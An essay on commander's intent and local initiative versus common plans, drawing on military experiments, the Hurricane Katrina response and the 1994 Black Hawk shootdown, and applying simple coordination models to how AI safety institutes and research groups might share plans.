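Pigeau and McCann see intent as a boundary. They picture the set of all possible solutions to a military problem, a much smaller set within it that is legal, ethical and professional, and a still smaller set within that which fits the commander's intent. This last set usually contains more than one solution. US Army doctrine also treats intent as a boundary, since the manual describes it as the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative.

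Neighboring units can predict each other's actions more easily if everyone looks for the solution the commander would choose. But if they treat the intent as a boundary, someone may find a solution the commander hadn't thought of.

### Shattuck's experiment

In an experiment published in 2000, Shattuck directly tested whether subordinates understood their commanders. The participants came from four active-duty American battalions, two of tanks, one of mechanized infantry and one of cavalry. Each battalion commander received an order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be prepared to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The battalion's four company commanders then had another week to write orders for their companies, which they presented to the battalion commander.

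The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practicing how to write orders.

The researchers then introduced two surprises. In one, the companies couldn't complete their assigned tasks but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they completed their tasks fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers considered the battalion's intent statement sufficient to guide a decision in both cases. The battalion commander predicted what each company commander should do, the company commanders explained what they would do, and the battalion commander then judged whether their responses matched the predictions.

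Sixteen company commanders each responded to two surprises, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53%, matched their intent. The researchers doubted six of those matches. In three cases, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and arrived at the expected response by coincidence. In the other three, the response was substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of 32 responses matched, or 34%.

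Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander didn't seem to do better. Their time under that commander ranged from a week to 21 months, but with only 16 people in the study, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

The successful company commanders first worked out where their own side and the enemy were. They cited the intent and the procedures in the battalion's order, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent. Some wouldn't act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned task even when an event nearby threatened the whole battalion's goals. One decided to move his company when there wasn't enough time, which would have let the enemy attack it from the side. In some cases the two commanders disagreed on what a doctrinal term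 such as "delay" meant.

Worryingly, this happened after the company commanders had briefed their superiors on their plans. Even when such a briefing shows that people understand the plan, it can't easily show what they will do when the plan stops working. Shattuck complained that Army schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in interpreting them.

The percentages are very rough. If the 32 responses were independent, the usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 36% and 69% on the first count, and between about 20% and 52% on the stricter one. The real uncertainty is larger, because each company commander gave two responses and all the responses came from just four battalions. Shattuck also didn't include a group that had orders without an intent statement, so the experiment can't show whether the intent helped, only that having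 one often wasn't enough.

### Did the test mark good answers as wrong?

Stewart objects that Shattuck's test measured the wrong thing. The battalion commanders decided what they would have wanted and then checked whether their subordinates had chosen the same action. But if an intent is a boundary, a subordinate can choose a different action and still be within it. The three responses that the battalion commanders accepted for "thinking along the right lines" may be examples of this. Stewart wants to know how many of the 15 rejected responses were also within the intent.

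The objection is strong, and it makes the stricter count of 11 hard to defend. If the battalion commanders were satisfied with three different solutions, there is little reason to overrule them. It still makes sense to exclude the three coincidences, because those company commanders had misunderstood the situation. That leaves 14 successes out of 32, or 44%, before counting any rejected responses that might have been acceptable.

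But some of the rejected responses were probably bad by any standard. A company commander who exposes the company to an attack from the side, or keeps following an assignment while the larger operation fails, hasn't found a creative alternative. Most of the unsuccessful commanders didn't refer to the intent, so any who stayed within it may have done so by luck. Stewart's objection shows that the test exaggerated the problem, but we don't know by how much.

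A close match between a subordinate's response and the commander's also matters more when other units rely on it. Shattuck wanted subordinates to respond as their commander would if the commander could see what they saw. Stewart agrees that this helps with coordination but thinks it can suppress creativity. If a neighboring company expects support on its left, a clever move to the right could get people killed even if it is within the intent.

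Stewart suspects that Shattuck's scoring reflects an American tendency to treat intent as a solution. *United in Fact?* (Firth, 2003) provides some evidence of a national difference. Andrew Firth, a British major at an American staff college, surveyed officers there and at its British equivalent because he doubted that the two armies understood their doctrine in the same way. In one question, he asked which mattered most to them as commanders: the task they had received, its purpose, or the higher commander's intent.

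| Most important to the officer | 30 British officers | 30 American officers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher commander's intent | Over 80% | 40% |
| Purpose | The rest | About 30% |
| Task | None | About 30% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few officers. But Stewart points out that it is hard to interpret, because the two groups may have understood "intent" differently. If American intent statements were full of details about the plan, American officers had less reason to look there for the larger purpose. Staff-college students are also a select group, and their survey answers don't show how they would behave in battle.

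Armies with different command styles can find it hard to work together. The American general Wesley Clark thought such a difference contributed to his disagreement with the British general Michael Jackson in Kosovo. Stewart also quotes a general with long experience of multinational command, who warned that mission command is likely to produce chaos among people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it. Coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders.

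### Can people learn to understand an intent?

Shattuck suggested that units practice with the method he had used to test them. A commander and subordinates would each record a response to a surprise, then watch the recordings together and discuss why their answers differed.

In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tested a simpler version with 166 American soldiers in 49 teams. The leader describes a situation and asks a series of "what if" questions. Team members explain what they would do and why, and the leader explains whether that fits the intent. A pocket-sized folding card reminds the leader of the steps. In one sample scenario, which doesn't involve fighting, a soldier returns from leave and reports seeing another soldier's wife flirting in a bar. The team has to decide what to do under the intent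 "Mission first. People always."

The teams had three to five members. Some were real units with their own leaders, while others were groups the researchers had assembled, in which one member acted as commander. After about 25 minutes of instruction, each team discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. The members answered questionnaires before and after, and the researchers compared the subordinates' answers with the leader's.

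The answers became more similar, and the teams became more cohesive. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Their ratings of the exercise were only mildly positive, around 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5. The researchers noticed that some leaders ran it much better than others.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the method works. The study had no comparison group, so any hour of conversation might have had the same effect, especially on people who had just met. The researchers repeated the questions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether the improvement lasted. The teams also didn't have to act on an intent when something unexpected happened. Two of the three researchers worked for Aptima, the company that helped develop the card.

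Still, the study fits Shattuck's finding that time together didn't obviously improve understanding. People can work together for 21 months without discussing what to do if the plan fails. An hour spent discussing that might well teach them more about each other's expectations, though nobody has compared the two directly.

There seems to be little later research that would settle the matter. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* studied an exercise with more than 200 participants, including a division headquarters and two brigade headquarters, one American and one British. It examined how people shared information and how aware they were of the situation, but did not repeat Shattuck's test, although the exercise was a good chance to do so with both armies. Klein's statements, Shattuck's experiment and Firth's survey are all more than 20 years old, and together they cover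 fewer than 120 officers and documents. They also come from army exercises and questionnaires, and soldiers share far more training than most civilian organizations can expect of their people.

More recently, *Leader Communication Techniques* asked participants to rate statements such as "With this lieutenant, I understand the purpose of this task." Such ratings measure whether people think they understand, which is much easier to find out than whether they actually do. Many of Shattuck's company commanders might also have agreed with the statement, at least until something unexpected happened.

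## What do after-action records show about plans and local initiative?

In Shattuck's experiment, which was an exercise, company commanders often misread what their superior wanted. Records of real operations show the same problems at much higher stakes. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many officials waited for instructions or requests, while Coast Guard crews acted on their own judgment and saved thousands of people. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after several American units had each departed from the common rules to suit their own work.

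### What a review can prove

In an after-action review, people compare what they meant to do with what they did, work out why the two differed, and decide what to change. The US Army has used such reviews for decades, and pilots and hospital staff now use them too, often calling them "debriefs". AHRQ, the American health research agency, tells medical teams in *Reviewing the Team's Performance* to start with an accurate account of the key events, then discuss why things happened, what to do differently and what to repeat. This is easier with a written plan to compare against, which the 2024 AI safety strategy lacked.

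Debriefs seem to work. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if it was about a specific event, was meant to improve and not to punish, drew on more than one source of information, and had participants work out lessons for themselves instead of having a coach tell them what they did wrong.

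The average effect of debriefs was 0.67 standard deviations, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a change in rank rather than in the amount of work done. An average team that held debriefs would do better than about 75% of the teams that didn't, instead of 50%. Three studies reported very large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect of 0.79. They included several kinds of training results, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Muñoz (2022) cites both analyses and a critical care review in which 16 of 22 studies of technical performance favored debriefs.

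Most of this evidence comes from small groups practicing a task. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's collection, the average team had about five members and the average debrief took 18 minutes. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, though the six from real work showed a similar effect (0.56). In 29 samples, the researchers only compared people with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain could be ordinary practice. The other 17 had a separate comparison group and showed at least as large an effect, which makes that explanation less likely. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator.

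Official disaster inquiries use a similar method under much worse conditions. The House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) compared what federal, state and local plans called for with what happened during Katrina. But the committee couldn't run the storm again with its lessons applied, and its witnesses had reputations to protect. Such an inquiry can establish who did what and when, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. The measured benefits of debriefs are also weak evidence about whether a government learns from a 500-page report.

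### Six years of planning for New Orleans

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. Emergency planners realized how badly prepared they were, and in 1999 they began planning for a storm that would flood New Orleans. According to a Senate committee's chapter on *Hurricane Pam*, they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no response. A contractor started gathering information in late 2001, but the project stalled for a year over budgets, staffing and disagreements about its scope.

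When the planners received more money in 2004, they had to spend it within months. Normally they would have written a plan and then tested it in an exercise. They didn't have time, so they ran the exercise first and used it to write the plan. To save money, they dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered.

More than 300 people met in Baton Rouge in July 2004 to plan the response to a fictional hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, trapped hundreds of thousands of people and killed more than 60,000. According to the House Select Bipartisan Committee, the participants' draft plan had color-coded diagrams of where to put pallets, traffic cones and trash bins at makeshift loading docks, but it didn't say which hospitals or airports to use.

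The planners postponed a follow-up meeting that September because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. They finally discussed transport in late July 2005. Participants judged that planning for buses and the people who would ride them was less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived, while a FEMA official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The city's emergency chief told the group he had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. The contractor sent FEMA a hurried draft of the transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina struck.

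### The storm

The plan helped even though it was unfinished. State officials had used lessons from Pam and earlier hurricanes to improve their scheme for reversing inbound highway lanes, and more than 1.2 million people got out in the two days before landfall. FEMA's director recalled that the Pam book "was flying everywhere." Doctors used the plan's idea of large triage centers to screen survivors.

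But many people had no car. The governor and mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but ordered everyone out of New Orleans only 19 hours before it. Once the levees broke, rescuers followed Pam's "lily pad" method, in which one group would take people from their roofs to the nearest dry ground and another would collect them from there. The first group did its job, but many survivors then waited for days on dry islands without food or water because no level of government had arranged the buses to collect them.

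Officials also disagreed about what they had written. The emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, saw the plan as a contract under which FEMA's trucks would arrive after two or three days, but he said substantial help took 11 days. The contractor's president saw it as a to-do list that state and local officials were meant to turn into detailed plans of their own. A FEMA official complained that the state had promised to do this for six subjects and made progress on only one. More than 300 people had spent a week in the same building working on the plan, but they left with different ideas of their obligations to one another.

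The federal government had its own National Response Plan, with a section for catastrophes that allowed agencies to send help before anyone asked. The Secretary of Homeland Security never invoked that section. Federal officials mostly waited for requests from state and local officials who had lost phone service and in some cases didn't know what they needed. The House committee concluded that officials seemed "to be waiting for the disaster that fit their plans".

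The committee blamed this on a lack of initiative, which is only partly convincing. The missing buses were a planning failure, because nobody on a flooded street could have found 600 of them. The delay in sending federal help is a better example of a lack of initiative, since the plan already allowed officials to act and they didn't.

### Why the Coast Guard did better

The storm left about 60,000 people in need of rescue, and the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 of them, though that figure seems to include some people evacuated from places other than rooftops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Coast Guard did this in *Coast Guard* (2006). According to the report, crews made their first rescue about nine hours after landfall, and three hours later 29 Coast Guard helicopters were working over New Orleans. Air and boat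 crews continued for 17 days without an accident.

Local initiative played a part. Coast Guard doctrine tells people on the scene to act within their authority without waiting for orders. One junior pilot flew a C-130 over the city to inspect environmental damage. She noticed that the rescue helicopters couldn't talk to hospitals or landing sites on the ground, so she dropped her inspection and spent the flight relaying messages between them.

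She could do this because of decisions others had made long before. The Coast Guard's commanders had issued a general intent for hurricanes: protect crews and equipment, carry out legal duties such as search and rescue, and reopen the waterways quickly. Its Gulf Coast units review and practice their hurricane plans every spring. Before Katrina they followed those plans, moving the district headquarters from New Orleans to St. Louis and flying aircraft out of the storm's path. They had also prepared instructions that crews could carry out if the phones failed and they had no communications.

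Training mattered at least as much. Coast Guard crews learn the same procedures everywhere, and inspectors visit air and boat stations to check that they still follow them. A pilot from Florida, a copilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska could therefore work together in one helicopter, and mechanics in Mobile could repair aircraft from any station. The service sent more than 45% of its aircraft to the Gulf. Without common procedures, many of those crews would have spent the first days learning to work with each other.

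The Coast Guard also had an easier job than FEMA in some ways. It rescues people every day, and its legal authority to do so doesn't depend on a presidential declaration. Each rescue was useful by itself, so in Jay Bailey's terms the crews were building a wall, while the agencies that had to move people from dry ground to a shelter were building a bridge. GAO says it is hard to tell exactly why the Coast Guard succeeded, and much of its evidence comes from interviews with Coast Guard officials, who naturally favored their own principles.

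Initiative worked less well where several organizations had to share the same space. The Coast Guard and the Louisiana National Guard ran separate rescue centers in New Orleans. Helicopters from different services used different radios and frequencies in airspace with little or no traffic control, which the House committee considered a serious collision risk. The helicopters sometimes covered the same area twice. Active-duty paratroopers moved into an area that the National Guard was already patrolling, and one paratrooper complained by email that Guard units came and went without telling anyone. Marines who arrived in Mississippi without vehicles had to borrow trucks from the overstretched Guard.

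Coordination was much better in Mississippi than in Louisiana. Active-duty units in Mississippi agreed to support the state's National Guard and worked through its operations center. A Marine general took on tasks from the state's commander without arguing about who was formally in charge. The comparison isn't quite fair to Louisiana, because Mississippi's police and fire services had survived the storm in better shape. Still, the units in Mississippi gave up little freedom, since they mainly had to tell one office what they were doing.

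The table separates what each task owed to the plan, to local freedom and to earlier preparation.

| Task during Katrina | The plan | Local freedom | Training and shared procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting drivers out of the city | Helped; officials had revised the traffic scheme | Hurt; the governor and mayor delayed the order to leave | Helped; officials had experience from earlier hurricanes |
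| Rescuing people from roofs | Helped; crews and aircraft were out of the storm's path | Helped; crews changed missions as needed | Helped most; strangers could form a crew |
| Moving survivors to shelters | Failed; nobody had arranged the buses | Made little difference | Lacking; a second Pam exercise never took place |
| Sharing the airspace | Weak; the national response and rescue plans didn't fit together | Hurt; each service directed its own aircraft | Lacking; the services used different radios |

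### Two helicopters over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies protected Kurds in northern Iraq by banning Iraqi aircraft from the area. Fighters patrolled the zone, a radar plane directed air traffic, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish villages. The operation ran for three years without a serious accident.

On the morning of April 14, 1994, two Black Hawks entered the zone before the day's first fighters had checked it for Iraqi aircraft. The written rules required fighters to go first, but the helicopters had long been entering before them. Their crews stayed on the radio frequency for traffic outside the zone, as usual. They also used the identification code for flights outside it, because nobody had made clear to them that a different code applied inside.

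Two Air Force F-15 fighters then arrived and picked up two slow aircraft they didn't expect on their radar. The pilots reported them to the radar plane. Its crew had spoken to the Black Hawks earlier that morning, but nobody on board warned the fighters that friendly helicopters were in the area. The F-15s checked electronically for the code and got no match. The lead pilot flew past for a look and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. He took his wingman's reply as confirmation, though the wingman later said he had only meant he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired a missile, and all 26 people on the Black Hawks died.

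The Air Force's accident investigation board found that the pilots had misidentified the helicopters and that the radar crew had made serious mistakes. It traced the chain of events back to the task force's headquarters, which hadn't given its units clear guidance, so they understood their responsibilities differently. Army helicopters and Air Force jets had never really been run as a single operation.

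Scott Snook, an Army officer who taught at West Point, thought this still left the main question unanswered, since most of the people involved were competent and had been doing their jobs in the usual way. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook explains the accident by "practical drift", meaning that people gradually depart from the written procedure. Headquarters writes rules for a dangerous day when all the units depend on each other. Most days are quiet, and some of the rules seem pointless, so each unit drops the ones that get in its way. The helicopter crews had good reasons to do so, because they flew low, their schedules kept changing, and waiting for the fighters would have delayed their work. Nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal. When the units eventually do depend on each other, each one assumes that the others are still following the original rules.

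Each unit's freedom therefore did no harm until it interacted with another unit's. Under the rules, the fighter pilots could reasonably assume that no friendly aircraft were ahead of them. The helicopter crews could reasonably assume that the radar plane's crew was looking after them. Both assumptions had been safe for years.

The accident had causes besides local freedom. The plan contained a sensible rule that would have kept the aircraft apart, but headquarters hadn't enforced it or written down the exception that everyone at the helicopter base knew about. The F-15 pilots had little training in recognizing helicopters, and Black Hawks with extra fuel tanks look rather like Hinds from above. The Army and Air Force crews didn't brief together, and their radios weren't always compatible. If any one of these had been different, the helicopters might well have survived.

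Snook's account also helps explain the Coast Guard's success. Its crews could freely change their missions, but inspectors kept their basic procedures from drifting. In Iraq, units were changing procedures that everyone else relied on, and nobody was checking the points where the services had to work together. A C-130 pilot who decides to relay messages becomes easier for others to find, but fighter pilots lose track of a helicopter crew on the wrong frequency, and the crew doesn't know it.

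### Bad intent and good intentions

These two cases involved plans that people didn't finish or didn't follow. Observers at Army training centers see a more ordinary problem: officers often can't get their intent across. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, written in the 1990s, Army captain Joel Dotterer described three common versions. Company commanders copy everything from the intents of the two headquarters above them, including matters a company can't affect. They receive several conflicting missions and try to fit them all in. Or they get such a vague intent from above that they can't tell what matters.

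Dotterer's remedy is for commanders to finish the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must..." and, if they can't, to ask a superior which task is most important. The advice is practical, but Dotterer doesn't count how often each mistake occurs or test whether the remedy helps. A single sentence also has no room for limits, and in Iraq the limit against entering before the fighters was arguably the most important thing to write down.

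Asking people whether they have understood isn't much of a safeguard either. Payne, in *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, retells a sergeant major's story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by asking everyone whether they understood the mission. They all said yes, but as soon as he left, they began asking each other what he had meant. Payne thinks they were afraid to look confused in front of him.

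General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, said in an article the Army published in 2019 that "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" day to day. General Stephen Townsend, who was in charge of training and doctrine, added that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". According to the Army's leaders, years of mandatory training had left junior officers with few chances to make their own decisions.

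The Army responded with the 2019 manual, the latest of many rewrites. Ryan Alexander, an Army major, found in a 2020 student monograph that the Army had rewritten one of its command manuals five times since 2003, another four times and a third three times. He blames some of the confusion on the rewriting. He also points out that Townsend ended his article on mission command by calling it "just good leadership", which makes it hard to say what anyone should do differently.

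The gap between official doctrine and practice makes the historical record harder to use. If a unit that officially practices mission command does badly, its officers may have had too much freedom, or none. An investigator has to find out what they were allowed to decide in practice, which the manual doesn't show.

### Which stories people keep

Writers of military doctrine want to teach initiative, so they choose stories in which it worked, such as Sherman's campaign in Georgia. Boards of inquiry meet only after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 units depart from their orders, and that this does some good in 70 cases, makes no difference in 25 and ends in disaster in 5. Whatever the real numbers are, doctrine writers pick from the first group and boards of inquiry examine cases from the last. Readers will therefore overrate initiative if they read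 only manuals and underrate it if they read only inquiries, and reading both won't show them the proportions.

The Katrina investigations are biased toward both failures and successes. The House committee studied a disaster, but it also singled out people whose initiative had paid off. One of them, nursing home owner Mike Ford, moved patients out of his three homes before the storm, largely because he had worked closely for years with the parish's emergency director. It was a good decision, but if Katrina had turned away at the last moment, as Georges did, he would have put frail people through a dangerous journey for nothing, and the committee would never have heard of him. GAO studied an agency that had already come through two congressional investigations with little criticism.

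Judging decisions by their results causes the same trouble over a longer period. For three years, the helicopter crews' habit of going in first seemed sensibly flexible, and an officer who insisted on the rule would have seemed pedantic. After April 14, the same habit seemed negligent.

Shattuck's experiment avoids some of this because he recorded how every company commander in his four battalions responded, including the dull and mediocre ones. Organizations can do something similar by reviewing ordinary operations as well as failures, and asking where people departed from the procedure even when it had no consequences. Reviewers looking at any quiet morning in 1993 could have found helicopters in the zone before the fighters had checked it, and then asked whether the fighter pilots knew this was happening.

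## When does following a common plan beat adapting locally?

People mostly record the triumphs and disasters of local initiative, so we can't tell from the records how much freedom groups should have. A small model can't settle that either, but it shows that the answer depends mostly on how much the groups need to act alike and whether a change affects all of them or only one.

### Two institutes and one number

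Suppose government institutes in two countries each decide how many weeks of testing a new AI model needs before release. They have agreed on ten. Then AI changes in a way that affects both countries, and the right number rises or falls by two weeks, with equal chances. Each country's own conditions, such as how many trained testers it has, move its right number up or down by one more week, also with equal chances.

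An institute loses something if it tests for the wrong length of time. It also loses something if the two institutes differ, because developers will go to the more lenient country first. The weight on acting alike is w, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for fitting conditions. The model squares the errors, so being two weeks off is four times as bad as being one week off:

loss = (1 − w) × (weeks from the institute's own best number)² + w × (weeks between the two institutes)²

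The variance of a change is its average squared size. The common change has variance C = 2² = 4, and each local change has variance L = 1² = 1.

If both institutes keep to the fixed plan of ten weeks, they never differ, but each is three weeks off half the time and one week off the other half. The average squared error is therefore (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which is C + L. If each adapts fully to its own conditions, it always tests for the right length of time, but the two differ by two weeks whenever their local changes go in opposite directions. This happens half the time, so the average squared gap is 2, or 2L. If they ignore their local conditions and follow only the common change, both moving to twelve weeks or both to eight, they never differ, and each is always one week off.

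| What the institutes do | Expected loss for each | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the fixed plan | (1 − w)(C + L) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Adapt fully to their own conditions | 2wL | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Follow the common change together | (1 − w)L | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The fixed plan beats local adaptation only when w exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Local adaptation still wins at w = 0.5, where acting alike matters as much as fitting conditions, because the common change pushes the institutes in the same direction even if they never speak to each other.

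That threshold depends on how much the world changes. If the common change were four weeks instead of two, the fixed plan would win only above about 0.89. With no common change, it would win above 1/3, because local differences would be the only thing the plan didn't account for.

Following the common change together beats the fixed plan whenever w is below 1, and beats local adaptation whenever w is above 1/3, because it corrects the larger error, the outdated plan, without creating a gap between the institutes. The institutes can do better still by following the common change and then moving part of the way toward their local needs. At w = 0.5, moving a third of the way is best and cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.33.

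### What a shared picture requires

So far we have assumed that the institutes know exactly what they need. Suppose instead that each misreads its own conditions by a week in one direction or the other, giving an error variance of 1. At w = 0.5, the loss from local adaptation rises to 2.5, the same as under the fixed plan. Most of the extra loss comes from larger differences between the institutes' choices, because their mistakes are independent.

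A shared picture can also be wrong. If both institutes follow one reading of the common change that is a week off, the loss is 1.0, compared with 2.0 if each makes its own independent, equally accurate reading. A single reading that everyone uses therefore helps, even if it is no more accurate than the readings people could make for themselves.

Everyone has to receive the update, though. If one institute follows the common change and the other still uses the old plan, the average loss at w = 0.5 is 3.5, which is worse than if neither had heard about the change. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots over Iraq had a similar problem, since the crews had informally changed a rule that the pilots still relied on.

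Somebody therefore has to watch for changes that affect every group, tell them apart from local ones, and tell every group about them at about the same time. The groups have to trust the update enough to act on it when their own impressions differ, and they have to be free to change what they are doing.

### Headquarters and stubborn leaders

The model assumes that the institutes want the same outcome and tell each other the truth. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) drops those assumptions. It applies the same kind of loss to two divisions of a company, but leaves out the common change. Each manager knows only the conditions in their own division and cares more about its profits than about the other division's. Either headquarters collects reports from both managers and makes both decisions, or the managers talk to each other and each decide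 for their own division.

Even when coordination matters a lot, headquarters may not be the best choice to make the decisions, because managers exaggerate. A manager who wants twelve weeks and expects headquarters to compromise will ask for fourteen. The more coordination matters, the more headquarters compromises and the more the managers exaggerate. When the managers make the decisions themselves, they exaggerate less as coordination matters more, because each becomes more willing to listen to the other. Headquarters still gets more accurate reports than the managers give each other, but each manager already knows their own division's conditions without a report.

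Centralization is therefore better only if coordination matters a lot and the managers are strongly biased toward their own divisions. If each manager gives their own division's profits less than about one and a half times the weight of the other's, letting the managers decide works better, however much coordination matters. Alfred Sloan ran General Motors roughly this way. In 1923 he set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while the division managers kept control of their own operations.

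By this reasoning, nonprofits that share an aim need a headquarters less than rival AI companies do, since the companies care far more about their own profits than about each other's. A regulator could act as the companies' headquarters. But Alonso and colleagues assume that headquarters wants what is best for everyone, which may not be true of a government. A funder that tried to direct the nonprofits would probably also get exaggerated reports, because every applicant has a reason to call its own problem the most urgent.

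A well-meaning leader can still cause confusion by changing direction. *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2012) models a leader who announces a mission based on early information. Followers begin work using the announcement and what they know themselves. The leader then learns more and chooses the final direction. Because the followers have already acted by then, the leader has little reason to stick to the original mission. The followers expect this, so each tries to guess the final direction, and their actions diverge.

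A leader who trusts early information too much reduces the problem, because followers can expect the mission to last. The ideal amount of stubbornness is small, and a leader who never changes course does more harm than good. If the leader's early information, the leader's later information and each follower's information are equally accurate, a rational leader would give the early and later information equal weight. Bolton and colleagues' formula implies that the best leader for the organization would give the early information about 53% of the weight.

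They also consider a leader who learns by watching the followers, which can lead to two outcomes. In the "dictatorial" one, everyone copies the announced mission, so the leader learns nothing from them. In the one they call "lead-by-being-led", followers act partly on what they see for themselves, so they coordinate less well but the organization fits its environment better. If the leader is too stubborn, only the dictatorial outcome is possible. A shared picture of AI risk has the same weakness, since nobody can update it if every group does what the last update recommended.

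Contracts don't solve the leader's problem. The organization could promise to penalize the leader for changing direction, but once the followers had acted, everyone would gain by waiving the penalty. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's promise to pause. Even if Anthropic was right to revise the promise, some people had already chosen jobs and research projects partly because of it.

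### Research needs some disagreement

Groups benefit from acting alike when one group's action makes the same action by another more valuable, as when two countries adopt the same testing rule. Matsuno's *Conformity and Leadership in Organizations* finds that a culture of conformity is best in such cases, but that the opposite culture is best when one person's action can substitute for another's. This is often true of research, where a second laboratory adds little by finding a solution that the first has already found.

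Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a fable about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. The photographs are more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses them. They still haven't found the structure, because in this case only guesswork would have succeeded.

To illustrate how much the chemists might gain by splitting up, suppose there are ten laboratories, and that with unlimited effort the photographs would have a 50% chance of success and guesswork 30%. Each extra laboratory using a method adds less than the one before, with n laboratories achieving a fraction 1 − e^(−0.3n) of that method's maximum chance. As in Kitcher's model, at most one method can work. If all ten laboratories use photographs, the chance of success is about 48%. If six use photographs and four use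 guesswork, it is about 63%.

Nobody has to assign the laboratories to methods. Kitcher supposes that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Guesswork then becomes attractive because so many others are using the photographs. In the example, the laboratories settle into a split of seven and three, which gives a 62% chance of success, almost as good as the best division.

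Adapting locally can fail when a method needs many people before it achieves anything. The first person to switch to it gains nothing, so everyone may stay with the popular method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help by moving a whole team to the other method at once. If there are too few people to exploit even one such method fully, they should all work on the more promising one.

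A research community can also abandon a good idea because of bad luck. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who are considering a new treatment. It is better than the old one, but only two of them believe so and try it. Both get slightly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance. After all four share what they know, none thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tests it again. If one of the two hadn't heard about the other's result, she would have continued and might have discovered the mistake.

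In Zollman's computer simulations, groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbors reached the right answer more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with other settings and found that this advantage, which seems to favor keeping research groups apart, is confined to a narrow range of them. Zollman had compared treatments with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%.

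Even when the treatments are almost equal, larger communities also gain little from sparse connections, probably too little to justify the extra time. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the sparsely connected group was right 100% of the time and took an average of 1,977.

Sparse communication therefore helps mainly when a few researchers have little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Some alignment research may fit this description, with perhaps three teams testing an idea in small experiments and getting ambiguous results. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than withholding results, such as having some researchers keep exploring an unpopular idea and requiring more data before the field treats a question as settled.

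Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in groups of people, not only in simulations. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which someone in the group found the best solution in 44.1% of trials when members couldn't communicate, compared with 33.3% when they communicated constantly. But the average member did worse without communication, because nobody could copy a good solution. That might be acceptable if a field needs only one success, but bad if every company has to protect its own models. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews such work and concludes that diversity helps on difficult problems, does little for easy ones, and often delays agreement.

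Diversity also helps when conditions change. If everyone adopts the best current method, people will be slower to learn that it has stopped being the best, according to Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*. Fast communication makes this more likely, because everyone finds that method quickly. So the people who maintain a shared picture should want a few groups to keep checking things that don't matter according to that picture.

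### One mistaken group can be enough

Independent attempts are good for research because the field can use the best one and ignore the rest, but they are dangerous when any one group can do harm that the others can't undo. Suppose each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful step. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one group takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty groups, the chance is about 64%.

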